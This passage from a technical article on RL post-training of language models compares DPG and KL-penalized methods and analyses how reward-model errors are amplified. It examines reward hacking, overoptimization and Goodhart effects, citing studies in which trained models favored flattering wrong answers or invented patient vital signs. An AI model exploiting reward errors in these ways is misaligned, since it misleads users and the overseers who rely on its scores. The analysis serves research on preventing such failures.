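*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports the opposite result, with higher scores and more entropy under forward KL. But its reverse-KL run differentiated the k3 estimator directly, so on average it followed the forward-KL gradient, as penalized GRPO does. The experiment therefore compared two estimates of forward KL, one based on the teacher's most likely tokens and the other on a single sampled token. Its result is better evidence for using a less noisy estimate than for choosing either direction of KL.

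### Possible reasons for passing over DPG

*DeepSeek-R1* and *DeepSeek-V4* explain many post-training choices but do not discuss DPG. Any reason given for its absence is therefore an inference about motives, even where researchers have documented the technical difficulty.

**Estimating Z.** Xu and colleagues document the difficulty of estimating Z for the squared loss, where a poor estimate of log Z can make updates erratic. For DPG, the computation required depends on the method of estimation. R1-Zero's batch sizes and 1.6 passes through the data imply about 208,000 different questions. Sampling 128 answers to each, as Kruszewski and colleagues did in their first Lean runs, would take 26.6 million answers, five times as many as the whole run used for training, and the estimates would need to be redone whenever the reference model changed. Yet on Lean, estimates from the four attempts already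 in the batch worked about as well, so the extra computation alone is a weak reason not to use DPG.

**Importance weights on long answers.** DPG's weights become noisier as answers get longer. If the logarithm of each token's factor in p(x)/π(x) varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the log-weight has a variance of 0.0025·T over T tokens. A common measure of the usable share of weighted samples is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. If the weights are roughly log-normal, this share is

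exp(−0.0025·T)

α-DPG raises the ratio to the power 1 − α, which multiplies the exponent by (1 − α)². The table shows the usable share before any cap on the weights.

| Length in tokens | DPG (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 54% | 98% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.2% | 78% |
| 32,768 | about 10⁻³⁶ | about 10⁻⁹ | 44% |

The weights do little harm at 40 tokens, the length of the GPT-2 texts. But at the lengths R1-Zero could reach, DPG would learn from almost none of its samples, and only values of α near reverse KL would leave a reasonable number of usable ones.

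These figures depend heavily on assuming independence. For log-normal weights, the usable share of samples equals exp(−2·KL(p||π)), so length matters only if the divergence between policy and target grows with length. If a policy differed from its target at only a few decisive points, its samples could be 10,000 tokens long and still be mostly usable.

Numerical errors do tend to accumulate, though. Developers usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the token probabilities from two such programs running a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that their ratios fluctuated widely for unlikely tokens, even with identical parameters. The paper also derives a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy. One form of the bound has an error term that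 grows with T·(T − 1), where T is the length in tokens, so the term is about a hundred times larger at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000.

PPO and GRPO avoid multiplying these ratios by using a separate ratio for each token, which introduces some error. The difficulty of multiplying the ratios is well documented and is the most plausible obstacle to using DPG on long answers. However, α-DPG with α = 0.5 did learn from Lean outputs of up to 8,192 tokens once the researchers used a more precise number format.

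**Training without a KL penalty.** A developer who discards the reference model cannot use DPG, because computing the target requires a(x). *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports discarding it because the policy and reference together did not fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. Limited memory can't be DeepSeek's reason, since its system loads more than ten teachers.

A KL penalty can still be needed when a reliable checker provides the reward. R1-Zero kept a weak one, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers also use KL penalties with checkable rewards. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its error rose during training. Adding a penalty prevented this. That penalty measured drift from the policy that had generated the samples, so it stabilized the updates without preserving an original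 distribution.

With one attempt per theorem on Lean, unpenalized GRPO scored eight points higher than DPG, but with 256 attempts it covered fewer theorems. A developer comparing single-answer accuracy would therefore choose GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* reports AIME accuracy for single answers and for a majority vote, which depends more on agreement among answers than on coverage. It is an inference that these measures influenced the choice of method, though a natural one for a product that usually shows its user one answer.

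DPO is a simpler preference method. It compares two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels and training needs only stored pairs. This simplicity may well have reduced interest in DPG for chat models, but it explains little about DeepSeek, which used RL with reward models for general requests in R1. In V4, DeepSeek replaced those reward models with a language model that judges answers by written criteria and is also trained with RL.

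**The evidence comes only from small models.** DeepSeek-V4's larger model has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the DPG experiments, and seven times as many active parameters. Using a method untested at that scale is a considerable risk. This reason is also an inference, and it is partly self-perpetuating, because the method stays untested at scale until someone takes the risk.

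### How noise can narrow a moving target

Huang and colleagues' October 2026 analysis adds an argument about how noise affects a long run. It starts from the result described earlier that, when a student matches its teacher, forward-KL gradients stay noisy while reverse-KL gradients vanish. The proof covers supervised distillation, not DPG with the Z baseline.

They tested the difference with teachers both close to and far from the student. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. JustRL is a separately developed 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

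| Student | Teacher | Student before training | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same model after 50 GRPO steps | 8.10 | 12.95 | 16.78 | 17.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same model after 100 GRPO steps | 8.10 | 17.82 | 19.81 | 20.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same model after 200 GRPO steps | 8.10 | 23.76 | 26.07 | 26.63 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL | 53.56 | 72.27 | 72.94 | 72.04 |
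| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.27 | 72.27 | 47.46 | 3.18 |

When the teacher was similar to the student, reverse KL led by at most one point, and each run used a single seed. Those students also outscored their teachers, which matching alone cannot explain. In the last row, where student and teacher differed greatly, reverse KL nearly destroyed the student's ability, while supervised training tripled its score. Pipelines that distill from specialists with the same origin as the student avoid much of this risk.

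In the simplest case of a target that moves with the policy, a model repeatedly trains on its own samples, all with a reward of 1. The average update is zero, but each batch shifts the probabilities at random, and the next batch comes from the shifted model. Suppose two outputs have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for an entropy of 0.611. A random shift of 0.1 toward the more likely output lowers the entropy to 0.500, and an equal shift the other way raises it to 0.673. The average entropy falls to 0.587, although the average probabilities do not change.

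Huang and colleagues prove this for plain gradient descent, provided that entropy is concave along the possible updates. They also ran the experiment with a reward of −1 for every sample, which pushes likely outputs down more often than unlikely ones. If frequent updates to common outputs were the only cause of collapse, entropy should have risen, but it fell over the long run. Noise is therefore a second cause of narrowing, alongside the head start for common outcomes that Sinha and colleagues describe.

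A target based on a fixed reference limits this process by continually pulling the policy back to the same proportions. If the reference is reset periodically, the accumulated noise becomes part of the next reference. Subtracting the group's average reward also helps, because a group with equal rewards then produces no update. In the ablations, such baselines slowed the loss of entropy.

### A penalty on correct answers only

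The same paper proposes a remedy called conditional KL. The penalty is KL(π⁺||a⁺), where π⁺ is the policy restricted to correct answers and a⁺ is the reference model restricted in the same way, which is the filtered target. Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones does not change the penalty as long as the proportions among correct answers stay the same. If the policy can represent the filtered target, that target is therefore the optimum of reward minus this penalty for every β above zero. With the ordinary KL penalty, the optimum approaches the filtered target only as β goes to zero.

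The estimate needs neither Z nor importance weights. For each correct answer in a group, training computes log(π(x)/a(x)) and subtracts the average over the group's correct answers. If three correct answers have log-ratios of 2, 2 and 5, the centered values are −1, −1 and 2. The penalty lowers the probability of the third answer and raises the probabilities of the other two. Wrong answers receive no penalty.

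Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH dataset with GRPO and each kind of penalty. Conditional KL with a weight of 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a weight of 0.3, and it reached higher accuracy throughout 20 passes over the data. Total entropy would have been misleading because wrong answers were usually several times more varied than correct ones.

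Without any penalty, the model did best on problems similar to its training data, but its pass@k collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 problems. Conditional KL generalized better than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. These results come from single-seed runs on a small model. The estimate gives no signal unless a group contains at least two correct answers, which happens in only about 5% of groups with the four answers per question used in these runs and a pass rate of 10%. It also leaves out correct answers that the policy has stopped producing, so conditional KL can slow the loss of such answers but, unlike DPG's large weights, does little to recover them.

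## Whether a fixed target inherits reward-model errors

Conditional KL, like every method that fits a filtered target, depends on a checker that recognizes correct answers. Lean's proof checker is very reliable, but a reward model trained on human preferences makes mistakes. Some of these are exploits, outputs that the model scores highly but people would not value. The tilted target a(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z includes the reward r and therefore its mistakes, so a policy that matches the target perfectly produces exploits at the rate the formula gives.

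### An exploit in the tilted target

Suppose 98.9% of the reference model's outputs are ordinary, 1% are good and 0.1% are exploits, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3 respectively. Good outputs have a true value of 1 and all others have a true value of 0, so a policy's average true value equals its share of good outputs.

| Target | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average score | Drift from reference |
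|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 95.4% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 67.4% | 5.0% | 27.5% | 0.88 | 1.37 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 2.98 | 6.80 |
| Filtered, score of 1 or more | 0% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 1.18 | 4.51 |

As β falls from 1 to 0.5, true value rises from 0.026 to 0.050. At β = 0.25 it drops to 0.003, below the reference model's 0.010, while the average score keeps rising. The ratio of exploits to good outputs is 0.1·exp(2/β), so exploits outnumber good outputs whenever β is below 0.87. Tuning β helps little, since no setting raises true value above 0.051. The reward model is right about 99.9% of the reference model's outputs, so its mistake would barely affect the result of an ordinary accuracy test.

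*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a task small enough to compute the tilted target exactly. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had to choose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user had said they believed. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The reward came from a language model prompted to reward agreement with the user. Under the tilted target with β = 0.25, the error rate was 37.7%. The researchers trained no policy, so neither the optimizer nor the divergence can explain the rise. However, they chose a reward that favors flattery, so the size of the rise is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

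### How far a target can amplify an error

A filtered target multiplies the probability of each passing output by 1/Z and removes the rest, so any set of outputs E satisfies

p(E) ≤ a(E)/Z

In the example, 1.1% of outputs score 1 or more, so the filter multiplies an output's probability by at most 91, and exploits rise from 0.1% to 9.1% of outputs. This share doesn't depend on β or on how far the exploit's score exceeds 1. Raising that score from 3 to 6 would increase the exploit share from 28% to 99% under the tilted target with β = 0.5, but leave the filtered target unchanged.

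This protection comes from the yes/no reward rather than from forward KL. KL-penalized RL can provide the same protection if the developer caps every score at 1. With the cap and β = 0.1, the tilted target has about 9% exploits and 90% good outputs.

A filter that required a score of 2 would accept only exploits. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) derives a limit on how many unsafe outputs an imperfect safety filter accepts. Let e be the filter's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs, t its acceptance threshold and Z the share it accepts. Every unsafe output that passes has an error of at least t, so these outputs are at most e²/t² of the reference model's outputs and at most e²/(t²·Z) of the filtered target. The second limit is weak when few outputs pass. With e = 0.05 and t = 0.5, it is 10% if a tenth of outputs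 pass, but 100%, which is no guarantee, if only 1% pass.

The 1/Z bound also helps explain why conditional DPG still produced fluent French under the same flawed test that REINFORCE passed by appending digits to its translations. A filtered target can't make translations with appended digits common if the reference model almost never writes them.

Returning the highest-scoring output that passes the filter removes much of this protection. Suppose 1% of the reference model's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output. Wachi and colleagues calculate that this method will then return an unsafe output 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500.

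Changing the penalty can also limit amplification. If (β/2)·χ² replaces the KL term, where χ² = Σ π(x)²/a(x) − 1, the optimum becomes

p(x) = a(x)·max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An output's weight now grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. In the exploit example, β = 0.013 gives λ = 0, so an exploit gets only three times the weight of a good output. The target then has 77% good outputs and 23% exploits, far better than any tilted target. But this is the best setting, and at β = 0.002 or below only exploits remain.

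*Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes this linear weighting as the more pessimistic strategy and reports an argument that KL regularization can be too weak to prevent reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a related χ² penalty by assuming a known correlation between the score and the true reward and optimizing for the worst case.

### Overoptimization curves

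To measure true value cheaply, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized against these proxies with PPO or best-of-n sampling. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the drift KL(π||a), the gold score followed

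Best-of-n: d·(c₁ − c₂·d)

PPO: d·(c₁ − c₂·log d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = c₁/(2c₂). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the data to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, adding the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The gold score leveled off sooner, much as if they had stopped the run early. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

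An idealized calculation makes the finding less surprising. Suppose each update changes every log-probability in proportion to the reward minus its average, as a natural-gradient step does. After time t, the policy is proportional to a(x)·exp(t·r(x)), which is the tilted target for β = 1/t. Training without a penalty therefore passes through the tilted target for each β in turn, and a penalty only determines where it stops. In the exploit example, stopping at the best time would also give a true value of at most 0.051.

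As 1/β increases along this series, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and score under the current target, so the average peaks where that covariance falls to zero. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use conditions of this kind to choose how strongly to optimize, based on outputs with known true values.

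They also state that average true value has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. This needs an assumption that their theorem omits, that an output's true value changes direction at most once as its score rises. Suppose the exploit example had a fourth output with a score of 10, a true value of 1 and a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰. Average true value would peak near β = 0.48, fall to 0.003 at β = 0.25 and rise to almost 1 at β = 0.125.

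The amount of preference data also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the allowed drift, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further drift cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization. The bound covers every way of turning the comparisons into a policy, so choosing another divergence can't get around it.

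Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and reweighted them by exp(r/β), which approximates the tilted target without training. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score was nearly linear in √(log M) for both tilting and best-of-n. This five-hundredfold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. An exploit much rarer than one in 10,000 would usually be missing from such a pool, though a trained policy might still find it.

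Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but they can overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true value.

### Heavy and light error tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can compensate for reward-model error. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. The answer depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference model. The score has a heavy tail if P(U > u) falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(s·u)·P(U > u) grows without limit for every s > 0.

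They prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with drift arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction raises the probability of scores above u to c/u, which adds at least about c to the average. If P(U > u) = 1/u³ before the change and c = 10, the drift is 0.15 for u = 1,000 and 0.0003 for u = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, P(U > u) = exp(−u), the drift is about 10 for both values of u.

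If true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no drift from the reference model can't have noticeably higher true value than that model, however high its score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem proves that such policies exist but not that training will find them. Distribution matching has a more basic problem, because a heavy-tailed score makes Z infinite for every β and so leaves no tilted target to match. A model with a length limit has finitely many outputs and therefore a finite Z, but a few extreme outputs could dominate it.

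The paper's positive result requires light tails and errors that are independent of true value. The formal theorem doesn't mention independence, but the discussion makes clear that it is necessary. The tilted target shows why independence helps, because its weight splits into two factors:

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β)

If the true value V and the error X are independent under the reference model, V has the same distribution under this target as it would if the reward contained no error. The errors add to the drift but do not reduce true value. As β goes to zero, average true value grows without limit, provided V has no upper bound and Z stays finite.

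Exploits break the independence assumption because their errors are large where true value is low. It is also not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true value. In a counterexample from the paper, the true value V follows a normal distribution, and the score is exact except where V lies between −1 and 1, where the error averages zero but varies widely. The highest scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range.

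Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Including the best sequence in 1% of outputs would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a drift of 13.35. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests a penalty based on Rényi divergence as a remedy for heavy tails, but its experiments use rewards with artificially heavy tails.

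Reward hacking can occur even with light tails. The exploit example has only three scores, none above 3, but at β = 0.25 the tilted target still consists almost entirely of exploits. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true value also explains why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Sampling from the target without training

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, sample from the tilted target with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method called QAlign. Starting from one answer, QAlign picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The new answer replaces the old one with probability

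min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β)·L_old/L_new)

where L is the answer's length. Neither Z nor the model's own probabilities appear in this formula, so QAlign needs only a way to generate and score text. With enough steps, its answers follow the tilted target.

In best-of-n sampling, drawing more samples strengthens the optimization, whereas running more QAlign steps brings the answers closer to a fixed target. By Faria and Smith's approximation for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, best-of-16 resembles a tilted target with β = 0.62σ, and best-of-1,024 resembles one with β = 0.32σ.

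They compared several methods on Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks with 1,024 samples per question. On the one benchmark without short final answers, the voting methods chose the answer most similar to the others.

| Method | Uses the reward model | Choice of final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
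| Best-of-n | Yes | Highest score | 53.5% |
| Majority vote | No | Most common | 62.3% |
| Weighted vote | Yes | Most common, weighted by exp(r/β) | 59.2% |
| QAlign | Yes | Most common | 67.1% |

QAlign's lead over best-of-n overstates the benefit of a fixed target, because majority voting without a reward model also beat best-of-n, by almost nine points. Majority voting is a fairer comparison, and QAlign beat it by about five points. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n's error rate fell and then rose, while QAlign's kept falling.

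QAlign could still fail if exploits dominated its target. Suppose a chain rewrites the whole answer at every step and all answers have equal length. In the exploit example with β = 0.25, the chain would take about 1,000 steps on average to reach an exploit and would then stay there for about 106,000 steps. A shorter run might give good answers only because it had not yet reached its target.

Best-of-n does much better than the tilted target in the exploit example because it uses only the ranking of scores. It returns a good output if the n samples include at least one good output and no exploit, which happens with probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.989ⁿ. This probability peaks at 0.72 for n = 239 and falls to 0.37 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n raises an output's probability by at most a factor of n, so a fixed best-of-8 target, like the one in BOND's first experiments, contains at most 0.8% exploits.

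Khalaf and colleagues found that true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, using small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Choosing among the n answers with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, avoided the fall when they tuned β. In an artificial test where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, this method gained about 10% over best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onward. When score and true reward conflicted everywhere, the best policy was the reference model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking but may be too conservative in practice.

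### What the divergence adds

The choice of divergence affects how many exploits the policy produces only when training falls short of the tilted target, and falling short can be an advantage. At β = 0.25, a policy that never produces exploits but otherwise keeps the target's proportions has a true value of 0.36, about a hundred times the target's own. Its forward KL is infinite. Its reverse KL is 4.7, but reverse-KL training would not pull it back toward exploits, because its samples contain none.

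Reverse KL does not always favor leaving exploits out, though. At the same β, a policy that produces only exploits has a reverse KL of 0.009, so it is much closer to the target than the policy without exploits. At β = 0.5 the order reverses, with 0.32 for the policy without exploits and 1.29 for the exploit-only policy. A policy that can't represent the whole target may therefore drop an exploit with a small share or collapse onto one with a large share. Forward KL requires the policy to give exploits some probability in both cases, and an exact match gives them 99% at the first β and 28% at β = 0.5.

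Forward KL can also make an exploit spread faster. At the start of training with β = 0.25, an exploit's p/π is 991, so exploits contribute 0.001 × 991, or 0.99, to the average DPG update. Under reverse KL they contribute 0.001 × 6.9, or 0.007. The large weights that help DPG recover neglected good outputs also amplify exploits. Capping the weights at 10, as Kruszewski and colleagues did, would reduce DPG's figure to 0.01. Either method must sample an exploit before it can reinforce it, and about 60% of 512-output batches from the reference model contain none.

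The f-DPG sentiment task comes closest to testing this, since Go and colleagues fitted one tilted target with four divergences. But the classifier that supplied the reward also scored the finished models, so text that exploited the classifier's errors would have counted as a success. Human ratings of the same texts could show whether some divergences produced more exploits than others.

### Early stopping, several reward models and new labels

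A fixed target has two practical advantages over stopping early. Its end point is known, so training longer should not push the policy past it. The target's formula also gives the relative probability of any two outputs in advance, so a developer can check how common a suspected exploit would become compared with good answers.

A developer loses the first advantage by resetting the reference model during training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a study of diffusion models, identifies the tilt that accumulates over such resets as a cause of reward hacking. In the exploit example, four rounds at β = 1 produce the same target as β = 0.25, and exploits rise from 2% to 99% of outputs.

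Checking the target in advance works only for exploits that someone has already found. A 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit requires about 3,000 samples from the reference model. Ten samples from the tilted target with β = 0.5 would be enough, but they are hard to draw. An exploit with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ would probably go unnoticed until a long sampling run or a trained policy produced it.

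With early stopping, the developer doesn't have to choose β in advance and evaluates the actual policy instead of a formula. However, the developer must measure true value often enough to notice when it peaks. Choosing β well also requires measuring true value, so a fixed target does not remove the need for human judgment.

Averaging several reward models changes the target. Suppose three models agree on ordinary and good outputs, but one scores the exploit 3 and the other two score it 0. The exploit's average score is then 1. At β = 0.25, its share of the target falls from 99% to 3%, and true value rises to 0.34. If all three models score the exploit 3, averaging leaves the target unchanged.

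Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how shared mistakes limit the benefit of pooling models in a setting with yes/no answers. Pooling m equally reliable models whose errors have a correlation of η multiplies the squared signal-to-noise ratio by m/(1 + η(m − 1)). With η = 0.5, five models give a factor of 1.7, and the factor cannot exceed 2 however many models are pooled. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the estimated rewards of outputs that look unfamiliar.

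New human labels can correct a reward directly, but only if they cover outputs that exploit its errors. In the trivia task of Dandapanthula and colleagues, 256 labels on samples from the original model left the error rate above 33%, because most of those samples were already correct. Their envelope sampling method instead starts from the target that the judge defines and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs, which could become common if the judge changed. With 256 labels on outputs chosen this way, the error rate fell to 2.1%, below the original model's 3.1%.

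They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, including invented ones. Before training, another language model revised the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes. A language model supplied the labels in place of physicians. When the eight notes came from the original model, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained at least three invented vital signs. When they were envelope samples, the figure was 1.0%, compared with 1.6% before training.

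After correcting the reward, a developer can restart from the original reference model or continue from the current policy. In the exploit example, suppose one round at β = 0.5 uses the flawed reward, and a second round continues from the resulting policy with the exploit's score corrected to 0. After the second round, exploits still make up 21% of outputs. A single round from the original model at β = 0.25 with the corrected reward favors good outputs over ordinary ones as strongly as the two rounds combined, but leaves only 0.07% exploits. Restarting requires another full training run, but it removes the old reward's errors from the target.
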